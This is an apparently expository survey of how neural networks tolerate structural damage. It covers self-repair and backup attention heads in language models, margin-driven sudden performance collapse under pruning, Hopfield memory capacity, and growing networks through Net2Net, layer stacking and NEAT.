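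Suppose a feature should reach 10 but starts at 2, and each of five blocks halves the remaining gap. The gap shrinks from 8 to 0.25, and the third block adds 1. If someone deletes that block, the last two blocks start from a gap of 2 instead of 1, and the final gap is 0.5. The feature ends only 0.25 lower, a quarter of what the deleted block used to add. The last two blocks make up the other 0.75 by applying the same halving rule to a larger gap, so the network needs neither a spare block nor a new rule to absorb the damage.

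This account also explains why the blocks that shrink the image matter more, since each starts a new set of features. The direct evidence is suggestive. In a 50-layer residual network, Greff and colleagues used 5,000 images to compare each feature's intermediate values with its final value. In three of the network's four stages, the average difference was close to zero, and within each stage the spread of the differences shrank from block to block. But the spread would tend to shrink even if the blocks' additions were unrelated, because a running total tends to get closer to its final value as fewer additions remain.

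In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) found signs of the same overlap between layers in transformers that make predictions from tables of data. They then trained a model that runs a single layer repeatedly. It had 20% of the parameters of a six-layer model and performed about as well. But the original models were more sensitive to swapped layers than language models are, so layers whose work overlaps may still need to run in a particular order.

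### Self-repair in language models

Self-repair occurs when later components partly make up for a missing one within the same forward pass. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, by comparing two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how far that score falls when the experimenter replaces the layer's output with its output for a different prompt and lets all later layers recompute their outputs.

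On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, the total effect of replacing the output was usually smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because replacing the output also deprives later layers of information.

One reason was that a later attention layer increased its contribution. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, layer 20 added more to the preferred token's score than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The other reason was that some late MLPs, which normally lower that score, lowered it less once the attention layer was gone. Together, the two effects restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where both were strongest.

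In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts. An attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and each move their own information between tokens. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and very uneven. For the same head, later components might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the head's whole contribution on another, in which case the model did better without the head.

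Some of the repair involves no other component at all. Before its final step, the model rescales the stream to a standard length. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter, so rescaling magnifies everything that is left. Let S and S′ be the stream's length before and after the removal, z the token's original score, and d the head's direct effect. If the later components don't react and the replacement adds nothing, the score changes by

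$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z-\frac{S}{S'}\,d$$

Suppose the score z is 15, the head's direct effect d is 0.5, and removing the head makes the stream 2% shorter. The score then falls by 0.20 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100.

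Another part comes from a few neurons that partly cancel a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most active such neuron in the last MLP often restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect, although that MLP has 11,008 neurons. The neurons that did this varied from prompt to prompt.

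### Backups and brakes

A backup can do a missing component's job, whereas releasing a brake can restore only what the brake was suppressing. The best-documented backups are in GPT-2 small. When a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and John gave a drink to someone, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Three attention heads do most of the copying of her name, and researchers have identified eight others that take over when those three are missing.

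In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues measured how well backup heads compensate for the loss of the main ones. Removing the three main heads reduced the gap between the right and wrong names' scores only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their normal outputs, the gap shrank by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group separately.

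They also found the backups without using the existing labels, by ranking heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grew once the three main heads were gone. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. This figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, so the response is specific to the heads that are missing. Rescaling can't explain the result, because the ranking improved when they held the scaling fixed. The evidence outside this example is weaker. The ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

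Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that other parts of the network take over for damaged ones. They asked four language models whether simple statements were true or false, and in each model they found one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They changed those neurons' values in steps, where λ = 1 is the normal value, λ = 0 is the neutral midpoint, and λ = −1 is the value for the opposite statement. At each step, they measured how much later components contributed to the correct verdict.

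A backup that switched on only after a failure would contribute a constant amount at first and then suddenly more. Instead, the contributions followed an approximately straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Of the 81 components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.5 contributes −0.3 in the intact model, opposing the verdict, and +0.2 once the neuron's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the removal of opposition already present in the intact model.

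This is more compatible with the work on backups than it seems. The GPT-2 backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model. A line with own = 1.68 and γ = −1.11 gives both of their measured values, and Gong and colleagues found that removing more of the main heads increased the backups' response step by step. So these heads may well always follow a fixed rule and still do the missing heads' job. The straight lines are evidence against a separate emergency mechanism, though so far mainly for a single true-or-false task. In a smaller test on the GPT-2 example, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule.

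They also attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda did. The intervention probably explains the difference, because giving a neuron the value it would have for the opposite statement does not necessarily shorten the residual stream vector.

Whole layers also oppose one another in normal operation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the contributions neighbouring layers make to the stream in seven families of language models. In five of them, a layer's contribution typically pointed partly against the previous layer's, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The next layer opposed a contribution more strongly when the researchers doubled it, and often added something in the missing contribution's direction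 when they removed it, especially early in the network.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer proposes several features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. They didn't test this directly, but they found that the next layer completely cancels the previous layer's contribution along some directions and reinforces it along others.

### Training with parts missing

A network might also tolerate damage because it trained with damage, as GPT-2 did with dropout. Stochastic depth is a similar method that skips whole blocks at random. Under either method, the network can't rely on any one part being present, so it should learn to spread its computation across more parts.

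Training this way does not necessarily make the intact network worse. Veit and colleagues trained their 54-block network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step. Its final error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% after ordinary training, and the difference was not significant.

A network trained with stochastic depth, which randomly skips blocks, was only slightly more resilient to the deletion of single blocks than an ordinary network trained with all its blocks present. It was more resilient mainly because it depended less on the blocks that shrink the image.

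Language models can also develop self-repair without dropout or skipped layers during training. The researchers who first described the GPT-2 backups suspected that dropout had produced them, but McGrath and colleagues later found self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without either. Dropout may still help, as Lad and colleagues suspect it does in GPT-2.

GPT-2 also shows that a network can tolerate deletion well without its layers correcting their neighbours. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models are the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues found no such correction, perhaps because both include dropout. In the OLMo models, the correction was absent early in training and strengthened as training went on, so these networks learn it, and it does not result from their architecture alone.

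It is still unclear why ordinary training produces self-repair. No layer goes missing in normal use, so backup capacity seems like a waste of weights. McGrath and colleagues speculate that gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, which would act as a natural form of dropout. Rushing and Nanda think much of self-repair may be a by-product. The compensation from rescaling certainly is, since rescaling exists for other reasons and would compensate for a missing head even if that had never been useful. The same is true of the compensation from blocks that each reduce whatever error they receive.

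### Redundancy and degeneracy

Biologists distinguish two ways one part can cover for another. Redundancy means having identical copies, like a second pump of the same model. Degeneracy, as *Degeneracy* (2009) defines it, means that different parts can do the same job under some conditions but different jobs under others. Unlike identical copies, which share the same weaknesses, different parts may fail under different conditions.

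According to *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), establishing degeneracy requires finding several solutions that produce the same behaviour, describing how each one works inside, and testing them in situations for which they weren't selected. The GPT-2 backups come close to meeting all three conditions. They can supply the name when the main heads are missing, they are separate heads in later layers, and Rushing and Nanda found that on more general text they also move names when nothing is damaged. The backups are therefore working heads whose abilities overlap with those of the main heads, rather than idle copies.

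Most of the other mechanisms are neither redundancy nor degeneracy. Rescaling the residual stream and reducing suppression by other components both limit the damage without doing the missing component's work. Blocks that refine a shared estimate are closer to degeneracy, since they have different weights but overlapping effects. There is little evidence that ordinary trained networks contain exact copies of components. This overlap does not protect a model that loses its super weight or all of its critical neurons, because no other part does the same work.

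### Important parts with small effects

A small ablation effect correctly shows that the network is robust to losing a component, but it can be badly misleading about what that component does. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score and later components restore 0.3 when the head is removed, the measured effect is only 0.2. If later components restored the full 0.5, the measured effect would be zero, even though the head normally contributes to the score.

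Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair is often tolerable in practice. Researchers looking for the components behind a behaviour usually need to know only which ones matter, and the most important ones have effects so much larger than the rest that they stand out even when repair masks a large fraction of the effect. Borderline components are easier to miss, because repair varies so much from one head to another.

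Backups are harder to detect. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when components of the intact network are measured one at a time. Such tests can therefore miss both the backup and the component it backs up, just as they can miss critical neurons that substitute for one another. The remedy is to remove the main component and then retest the others, but this requires knowing which component to remove.

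The measured amount of self-repair also depends on the value that replaces the component's output. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. Setting it to its average, 2, removes the signal that distinguishes them. Setting it to 0 pushes the model towards the wrong answer on the true statement, because 0 is further towards "false" than the false statement's own value, and strengthens the right answer on the false statement. Ahmad and colleagues show that replacing an output with zero, its average or a value from another prompt changes the signal by an amount that depends on the data. Two experimenters who ablate the same neuron can therefore measure different amounts of self-repair even if the later components follow exactly the same rule.

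## When performance falls gradually and when it falls suddenly

Self-repair and overlapping layers limit how far a mutation shifts a network's scores. Whether the shift changes an answer depends on the margin, which is the gap between the network's two highest scores. An answer with a margin of 3 stays the same if the gap narrows by 1 or 2, but flips if it narrows by more than 3. A network's answers can therefore change abruptly even when the changes inside it are smooth.

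### Margins and the shape of the damage curve

Take two networks that each answer ten questions correctly with an average margin of 5.5. In one, the margins are spread out: 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. In the other, they are bunched between 5.05 and 5.95, at intervals of 0.1. Suppose that damage narrows every gap by the same amount:

| Every gap narrows by | Right answers, spread margins | Right answers, bunched margins |
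| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 8 | 10 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 10 |
| 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 8.5 | 2 | 0 |

If a structural change narrows every margin by d, the network's accuracy afterwards is the share of examples whose margins were larger than d. As d increases, accuracy therefore falls quickly through ranges that contain many margins and slowly through ranges that contain few.

Random damage makes performance fall more gradually, because it narrows some margins and widens others. If every margin starts at 5.5 and the shifts follow a normal distribution centered on zero, doubling the standard deviation from 2.4 to 4.8 raises the share of flipped answers from 1% to 13%. A sharper fall requires most margins to shift in the same direction, or the damage to accelerate. Damage from magnitude pruning accelerates because the method removes the largest weights last.

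### The margin-to-spread ratio

When a language model picks its next token, the right token competes with the whole vocabulary. To measure its lead, Li and colleagues define the margin-to-spread ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{z_{\text{right}}-\bar z_{\text{wrong}}}{\kappa}$$

The numerator is the right token's score minus the average score of all the wrong tokens, and κ is the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores. If the right token scores 12 and the wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 3, the ratio is 4.

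For each of 72 models with 30 to 600 million parameters, they took the median ratio over the tokens that the model predicted correctly. They also measured how much noise they had to add to the weights to raise the loss by 0.05 nats. Models with higher ratios generally tolerated more noise, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical. The correlation was about 0.88 among models trained with AdamW and 0.92 among those trained with Muon.

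Muon models had the higher ratio after training on little data, but AdamW models had the higher ratio after training on a lot. This resembles the reversal in fine-tuning, where AdamW overtook Muon on math at 320 training tokens per parameter in the 30-million-parameter models, but at only 10 in the 600-million-parameter ones. Li and colleagues prove a similar trend for a simple memory with one weight matrix. After one training step on enough facts, plain gradient descent gives a higher ratio than Muon, and its advantage grows with the number of facts, towards a factor of 3π/8, or about 1.18.

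The ratio is less reliable for comparing optimizers. AdamW models tolerated more noise than Muon models at every model size and amount of data, typically by a factor of 1.4, even where Muon had the higher ratio.

The ratio also averages over all the wrong tokens, so it isn't a margin in the usual sense. If one wrong token out of 100,000 scores 11.9 against the right token's 12, the ratio barely changes, but a tiny disturbance can flip the prediction. The noise test measured loss, so the correlation is evidence about how much noise a model tolerates, but it provides little evidence about whether accuracy will fall gradually or suddenly.

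### Errors over many steps

Long outputs can turn a small loss of reliability into near-total failure. If a task takes n steps, each with an independent probability p of being right, and all of them must be right, the probability of success is

$$P=p^n\approx e^{-n(1-p)}$$

| Reliability per step | 1 step | 50 steps | 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9999 | 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 95% | 61% |
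| 0.99 | 99% | 61% | 0.7% |

Damage that lowers per-step reliability from 0.999 to 0.99 would hardly show in a one-step test, but it would make a 500-step task almost impossible. The success rate on a task of n steps falls to one half when the per-step error rate reaches about 0.69/n, so longer tasks fail at lower levels of damage.

Real steps aren't independent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proposes a theory in which each error uses up part of the total deviation the task allows, so there is less room for later errors and success decays faster. But many wrong tokens are harmless, and a model sometimes corrects its own mistakes.

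He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, compared short and long outputs after removing parts of Mistral-7B:

| Version | Average of five multiple-choice tests | Average of five generation tests | GSM8K (school math) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 69.3 | 22.3 | 48.4 |
| Eight attention layers removed | 69.8 | 13.2 | 36.2 |
| Eight MLPs removed | 64.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

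They give two main reasons for the difference. First, errors persist because the model reads its own earlier tokens. Second, the model's last step turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, which magnifies differences. If a competing token's score rises by 2, for example, its odds against the other tokens rise 7.4-fold. This step never changes which token ranks highest, so it matters when the model draws tokens at random according to their probabilities but can't explain failures when the model always picks the top token.

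A model can also fail at long tasks while its writing stays fluent. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that the text quality of Qwen and Llama models stayed largely intact near the points where their math and coding scores dropped sharply. Compounding errors would explain this, since one wrong step can make a fluent solution incorrect.

### Picking the right answer but not producing it

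In multiple-choice tests, the correct answer also competes with fewer alternatives than in generation. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions in both formats to separate the ability to recognize an answer from the ability to produce it. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested it on 200 questions in each of nine languages. Each question came with a passage that contained the answer. In the open format, the model wrote the answer, always choosing its most probable next token. For multiple choice, they compared the probabilities the model gave to four possible answers.

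Of the questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model still picked the right option but no longer produced it for 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

In these cases, the first token of the right answer had usually fallen only a little way, to a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000. The answer had lost its margin but was still close to the top. Sampling gave the same picture:

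| Right answer appears | Intact | Pruned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the model always picks its top token | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| At least once in ten random samples | 57.0% | 56.3% |

When sampled ten times, the pruned model could still produce most of the correct answers it had lost, but it was less useful than the intact model because a user would have to know which sample was right.

Some of the gap probably comes from the grading. Asked when people discovered the Azores, the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century", which was marked wrong although it is only less precise. Showing the model one example question and answer reduced the damage pruning did in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5, perhaps partly because the example showed the expected style.

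The gap also appeared in Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and a second set of questions. It didn't appear in smaller Qwen3 models, where multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as open-answer accuracy. Those models seem to have lost the information, so a pruned model that gives a wrong answer may no longer contain the right one.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, used much more repeated sampling. They removed experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and ran it 2,048 times on each of 30 competition math problems. The intact model solved 29 of them at least once. With half its experts removed, the model still solved the same 29. With 80% removed, it solved 26 of those and the one problem the intact model had missed.

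The number of attempts needed to find those solutions changed much more. The intact model needed 20 attempts per problem to solve 90% of the number of problems it eventually solved. The model with half its experts needed 22 attempts to solve as many, and the model with a fifth of its experts needed 1,319 attempts and about 60 times as many tokens. This smallest model could still solve nearly as many problems as the intact one, but it was far less likely to solve many of them in one attempt.

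Lucky guesses may inflate the coverage figures. The answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 2,048 evenly distributed random guesses would include the right answer 87% of the time. Badly damaged models evidently don't guess that evenly, because a version with 30% of its layers removed solved only three problems when given 2,048 attempts. Removing half the experts also preserved coverage on average across four tests, two of which were coding tests, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

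### Sudden collapse after removing layers

Multiple-choice accuracy often stays nearly level as more layers are removed, then collapses. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to explain this pattern by tracking the margin, which is the right option's score minus the highest wrong option's score, through the network. They used the logit lens to read a prediction from the residual stream after each layer, and averaged the margin over many questions.

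In the intact models, this average margin was negative in the early layers and turned positive at layer 18 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 in Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues call the layers before this transition the Silent Phase and those after it the Decisive Phase. They repeatedly removed whichever layer changed the direction of the stream least. At first this removed mostly Decisive Phase layers, and accuracy held up. Accuracy collapsed when the removals reached the Silent Phase, and the average margin then stayed negative through to the output.

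They also compared the internal states of intact models with those of models missing half their layers. In the shortened Llama3-8B, the average state at the last layer most resembled layer 24 of the intact model, but the state at the token where the model chose its answer most resembled the much earlier layer 9. So a pruned network can retain much of its usual information about a text and still fail to use it to choose an answer.

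Models with a later transition tolerated fewer removals, with a correlation of −0.96. This is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only three models, two of which have transitions one layer apart, so the correlation largely reflects the difference between Qwen3-4B and the two Llamas. The logit lens can also mislead in early layers, where a negative margin may partly reflect a different representation format.

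Removing single layers from Llama3-8B gives a more complicated picture:

| Layer removed | Phase | Average accuracy, seven tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Silent | 74.8% |
| 17 | Silent | 68.7% |
| 18 | Transition | 73.7% |
| 19 | Decisive | 75.9% |

Layer 17 is clearly important, but removing layer 16 lowers performance by only about a point more than removing layer 19, so being before the transition isn't enough to make a layer critical. In the main experiment, the Silent Phase removals also came after many other layers had already been removed, so the collapse may depend on how many layers are missing as well as which ones.

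In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B, the average margin at the output shrank steadily as layers were removed and then crossed zero. This suggests a simpler explanation for the collapse in accuracy, which could happen without any equally sudden change inside the network.

Other sudden drops may begin when pruning reaches parts the network needs. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) reports such drops in both transformers and convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition. In one of its experiments, performance collapsed as the share of removed weights rose from 64% to 71%, and the additional changes to the network were concentrated in two types of component.

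### A collapse that can be calculated

The Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, has a threshold that researchers can derive mathematically. It has N neurons, each set to +1 or −1, and stores p patterns, each a random list of N signs. The weight between neurons i and j is

$$w_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{\mu=1}^{p}x_i^{\mu}x_j^{\mu}$$

where $x_i^{\mu}$ is the sign of neuron i in pattern μ. To recall a pattern, the network starts from it, or from a damaged copy, and repeatedly sets each neuron to the sign of its weighted input.

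Suppose the network starts exactly at one stored pattern. That pattern pushes each neuron towards its correct sign with a strength of 1. The other patterns add interference that follows a bell curve with standard deviation √α, where α = p/N for p patterns and N neurons. Every neuron therefore has the same margin and flips only if the interference exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. With 138 patterns in 1,000 neurons, this happens to about 0.4% of neurons in the first round.

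Each wrong neuron then feeds into the others, which weakens the signal and can flip more of them. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) calls these chains of errors avalanches. To find where they stop, let y be the final strength of the signal divided by √2 times the width of the interference. In a very large network, successful recall requires

$$\sqrt{2\alpha}=\frac{\operatorname{erf}(y)}{y}-\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}e^{-y^2}$$

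Here erf is the error function, which measures area under a bell curve, and the share of wrong neurons is ½(1 − erf y). As y increases from zero, the right-hand side rises to a peak of about 0.525 at y = 1.51 and then falls. Storing more patterns raises the left-hand side, which reaches this peak value when α is about 0.138.

At the peak, only 1.6% of neurons are wrong. With any more patterns, the equation has no solution, and the only remaining state is y = 0, where half the neurons are wrong, no better than chance. Recall fails suddenly because there are no stable states between these two error rates. By this calculation, a network of 1,000 neurons can recall 137 patterns reliably but fails after one or two more, though in practice the transition is less sharp in small networks.

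Cutting connections lowers this limit. Mimura, Kimoto and Okada, in *Synapse efficiency diverges due to synaptic pruning following over-growth*, treat random cuts as noise on the weights, as *Neural networks with nonlinear synapses and a static noise* (1986) did earlier. If a fraction c of the connections survives, multiplying their weights by 1/c doesn't change any neuron's sign. Each original weight is then multiplied by 1/c with probability c and by zero otherwise. This factor has mean 1 and variance (1 − c)/c, so the noise grows as more connections are cut.

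Solving their equations gives a capacity of about 0.138 patterns per neuron with all connections in place, 0.087 with half of them and 0.028 with a tenth. Losing half the connections therefore costs only 37% of the capacity. The same equations give a damage curve for a large network that stores 80 patterns for every 1,000 neurons:

| Connections left | Neurons wrong after recall |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.02% |
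| 80% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.3% |
| 45% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 50% |

The network can lose more than half its connections with little effect, but a slightly larger loss destroys its memory. The measure counts every wrong neuron, so the sudden change doesn't come from ignoring small errors.

Some Hopfield networks fail gradually instead. *Reducing a cortical network to a Potts model yields storage capacity estimates* (2017) reports that when only a very small, random share of the connections exists, the match between the recalled and stored patterns shrinks continuously, reaching zero at the storage limit. In such a sparse network, an error rarely returns to the neuron where it began, which probably prevents avalanches of errors. Transformers have no loops within a single forward pass, but they do when they read their own output or when an experimenter runs the same layers repeatedly.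 Naive looping can also end in collapse.

### Testing whether a threshold is real

A threshold comes from the metric if scoring the same altered networks differently on the same questions makes it disappear. The simplest test is to replace right-or-wrong grading with the correct answer's loss or margin. Perplexity is a poor choice because it exaggerates heavy damage.

By this test, the collapse after removing critical neurons is real. Removing the last of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's four critical neurons raises its loss from at most 3.2 to 14.3. The flat region that Chen and colleagues found under random noise is at least partly a product of right-or-wrong grading. *Beyond Single-Dimensional Compression* (2026) also reports that the shape of the curve differs between measures. Scores on language-understanding tests fell by 10% as compression rose to 30%, and by a further 25% between 30% and 60%.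 Language-modelling performance declined roughly in a straight line after the first 10% of compression. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two measures also used different tasks.

For long outputs, the experimenter should also vary task length. If the drop comes only from compounding errors, it should move to lower levels of damage as the task gets longer, roughly following the 0.69/n rule, and disappear when each step is scored separately. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025), a reasoning model's score on competition math fell by more than half when the share of weights removed rose from 40% to 50%. If a solution had 5,000 tokens that all had to be right, an increase of 0.00014 in the error rate per token would halve the success rate. So this drop alone isn't evidence of a threshold inside the model.

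Damaging the network in smaller steps also helps distinguish a steep but continuous decline from a true jump, because with enough measurements, only the continuous decline will show performance passing through intermediate values. If a whole neuron is the smallest part available, the experimenter can shrink its output gradually instead of removing it at once.

However, if each question has its own breaking point and these points are spread out, the average loss will rise gradually even though every answer fails suddenly. Experimenters therefore need to plot the loss for individual questions as well as the average.

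## Changing the structure and then training again

A network that fails right after a mutation can still be worth keeping. Further training changes all its weights together, so it can adjust the rest of the network to fit the mutation. The network's value depends on how much training this takes compared with starting from random weights.

### Retraining a pruned model

Engineers usually repair a pruned language model by fine-tuning it on a set of prompts and answers. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, got better results by replacing the answers with ones the unpruned model wrote, so that the pruned model learns to imitate the original.

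One study removed a quarter of the layers from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, choosing either the last layers or those whose output was most similar to their input. It then trained the shortened models on about 50,000 or 90,000 prompts. To fit the training on one graphics card, it stored the remaining weights in 4 bits, kept them fixed, and trained small additional matrices.

After this training, one pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B kept 91.4% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, 25.9 points more than after training on the dataset's own answers. On tests where the model must write out its answer, including math and coding, Llama kept only 63.4%.

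Small errors add up over a long answer, so some of this difference would appear even if training had restored every skill equally. To see whether better-matched training would close the gap, Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the remaining weights on solutions to GSM8K's training questions, then tested the models on new questions from the same set:

| Model | GSM8K score before pruning | Best score after pruning and retraining | Share kept |
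| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% | 25% |

They also tested problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the model produces only one digit, so errors can't accumulate. Pruning lowered average accuracy to 29%, compared with 10% for picking a digit at random, and retraining restored only part of the loss. So pruning damaged arithmetic itself, as well as the ability to carry out many steps in a row. When writing code, the retrained models still left parentheses unbalanced and used undefined variables.

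Much longer training doesn't necessarily fix this. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth is Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed and the rest trained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further, but it solved only 23.9% of GSM8K problems, about half the original's score. Pruning reduced accuracy on the one-digit sums from 58% to 13%, and all this training didn't restore it.

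The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since it comes from a single model. The model's developers report better results after further training on math, code and instructions. The 94 billion tokens of retraining are also less than 1% of the roughly 15 trillion on which Llama 3.1 was originally trained. The result shows that some abilities are slow to come back, but it doesn't show that they can't come back with more training.

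Recovery is much easier if the new task doesn't need the missing layers. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (D K, Fischer and Biemann, 2024) removed layers from the end of four language models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. It then trained the remaining layers for only 1,000 steps as text encoders, which turn passages into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Removing up to 30% of the layers made almost no difference. Removing 80% lowered the best model's score on a set of 15 tasks from 64.9 to 59.8.

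Results from before the 1,000 steps of training partly explain this. When D K and colleagues used each layer's output in the intact models as an encoding, a layer some way before the end worked better than the last one. The final layers seem to turn a representation of the text into next-token probabilities, which an encoder doesn't need. The training therefore probably didn't rebuild what the missing layers had done.

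### Growing a network without changing its output

Adding parts to a working network can also disturb it, especially if the new parts have random weights. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) avoided this by adjusting the network with each addition so that its output stayed the same.

Suppose a neuron outputs 4 and connects to the next layer with a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 2.4. To widen the layer, copy the neuron along with its incoming weights. The copy receives the same inputs, so it also outputs 4, and if both neurons connect with a weight of 0.6, they contribute 4.8. Halving both outgoing weights brings the total back to 2.4:

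$$0.3\times4+0.3\times4=0.6\times4$$

Copying a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies preserves the network's output for every input, because the two neurons always have the same output. Copying the neuron by itself would be a mutation, and halving the outgoing weights is the adjustment that compensates for it.

An exact copy of a neuron has the same incoming and outgoing weights as the original, so gradient descent changes both in the same way, and the wider layer never does more than the original layer did. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens therefore add a little noise to the copies, which slightly changes the output. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) enlarges language models with a method in which the noise cancels out. In the example, the outgoing weights could be 0.31 and 0.29, so the two neurons together still contribute 2.4, but they now receive different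 gradients and can learn different things.

Another solution is to let the new parts read from the old ones but not write to them at first. *SCALE* (2025) proves that a widened residual network keeps its original function if all the weights leading from the new part of the stream to the old part start at zero.

To make a network deeper, Net2Net inserts a layer that initially passes its input through unchanged. This works with ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. It doesn't work with the logistic sigmoid, which maps every number into the range between 0 and 1, because applying it a second time changes the result.

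Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens trained an image classifier with about 30% of the usual weights in most layers, widened it to full size, and continued training. The widened network reached the same final accuracy as a full-sized network that started from random weights, but took about 3 million steps instead of about 5 million. When they widened the small network with random weights instead of copies, it learned more slowly, so the matching adjustment saved training time.

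### Growth by plain copying

Language models can also grow without any adjustment. Kapl and colleagues grew models by copying the middle layers, whereas stacking places a copy of all the layers on top of the originals. Stacking changes the model's function, but *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* describes earlier work in which it sped up training more than widening did. Training evidently compensates for the change so quickly that preserving the function isn't essential.

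*UpLoop* (2026) stacks layers in two stages. To build a 32-layer model, it would train 8 layers and stack two copies to make 16. After more training, it would keep the first four and last four layers and put three copies of the middle eight between them. It copies the optimizer's record of past gradients along with the weights. Copying only the middle layers in the second stage seems wise, since language models are most sensitive to changes in their first and last layers.

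The benefit of growth shrinks as the small model trains for longer. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, carried out more than 450 training runs in which they either grew models or continued training them on new data. The final loss followed

$$L=A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\ln D_1}+E$$

where D₁ is the number of tokens before the change, D₂ the number afterwards, and the other letters are positive constants. A larger D₁ gives the grown model a better start, but it also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each further token helps less. If the exponent went from −0.10 to −0.05, for example, doubling D₂ would remove 3.4% of the loss above the floor E instead of 6.7%.

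At small training budgets, a billion-parameter model made by stacking a half-billion-parameter one beat a model of the same size trained from scratch. The model trained from scratch eventually overtook it, even though the comparison didn't count the tokens used to train the smaller model.

Heavily trained models also had larger gradients after the change. Liew and Kato take this as a sign that these models lie in a steeper part of the loss landscape, which fits Springer and colleagues' finding that longer training makes models more sensitive. The falling learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because when Liew and Kato grew models saved before the rate fell, the formula still fitted much better with the α₃ term than without.

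### How NEAT protects new structure

Net2Net's designers know which adjustment each addition needs, but an evolutionary search makes its changes at random, so new structure usually makes the network perform worse at first. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, point out that selection is therefore likely to discard a new connection before changes to its weight can make it useful. Their method, NEAT, evolves a network's weights and wiring together and gives new structure time to adapt.

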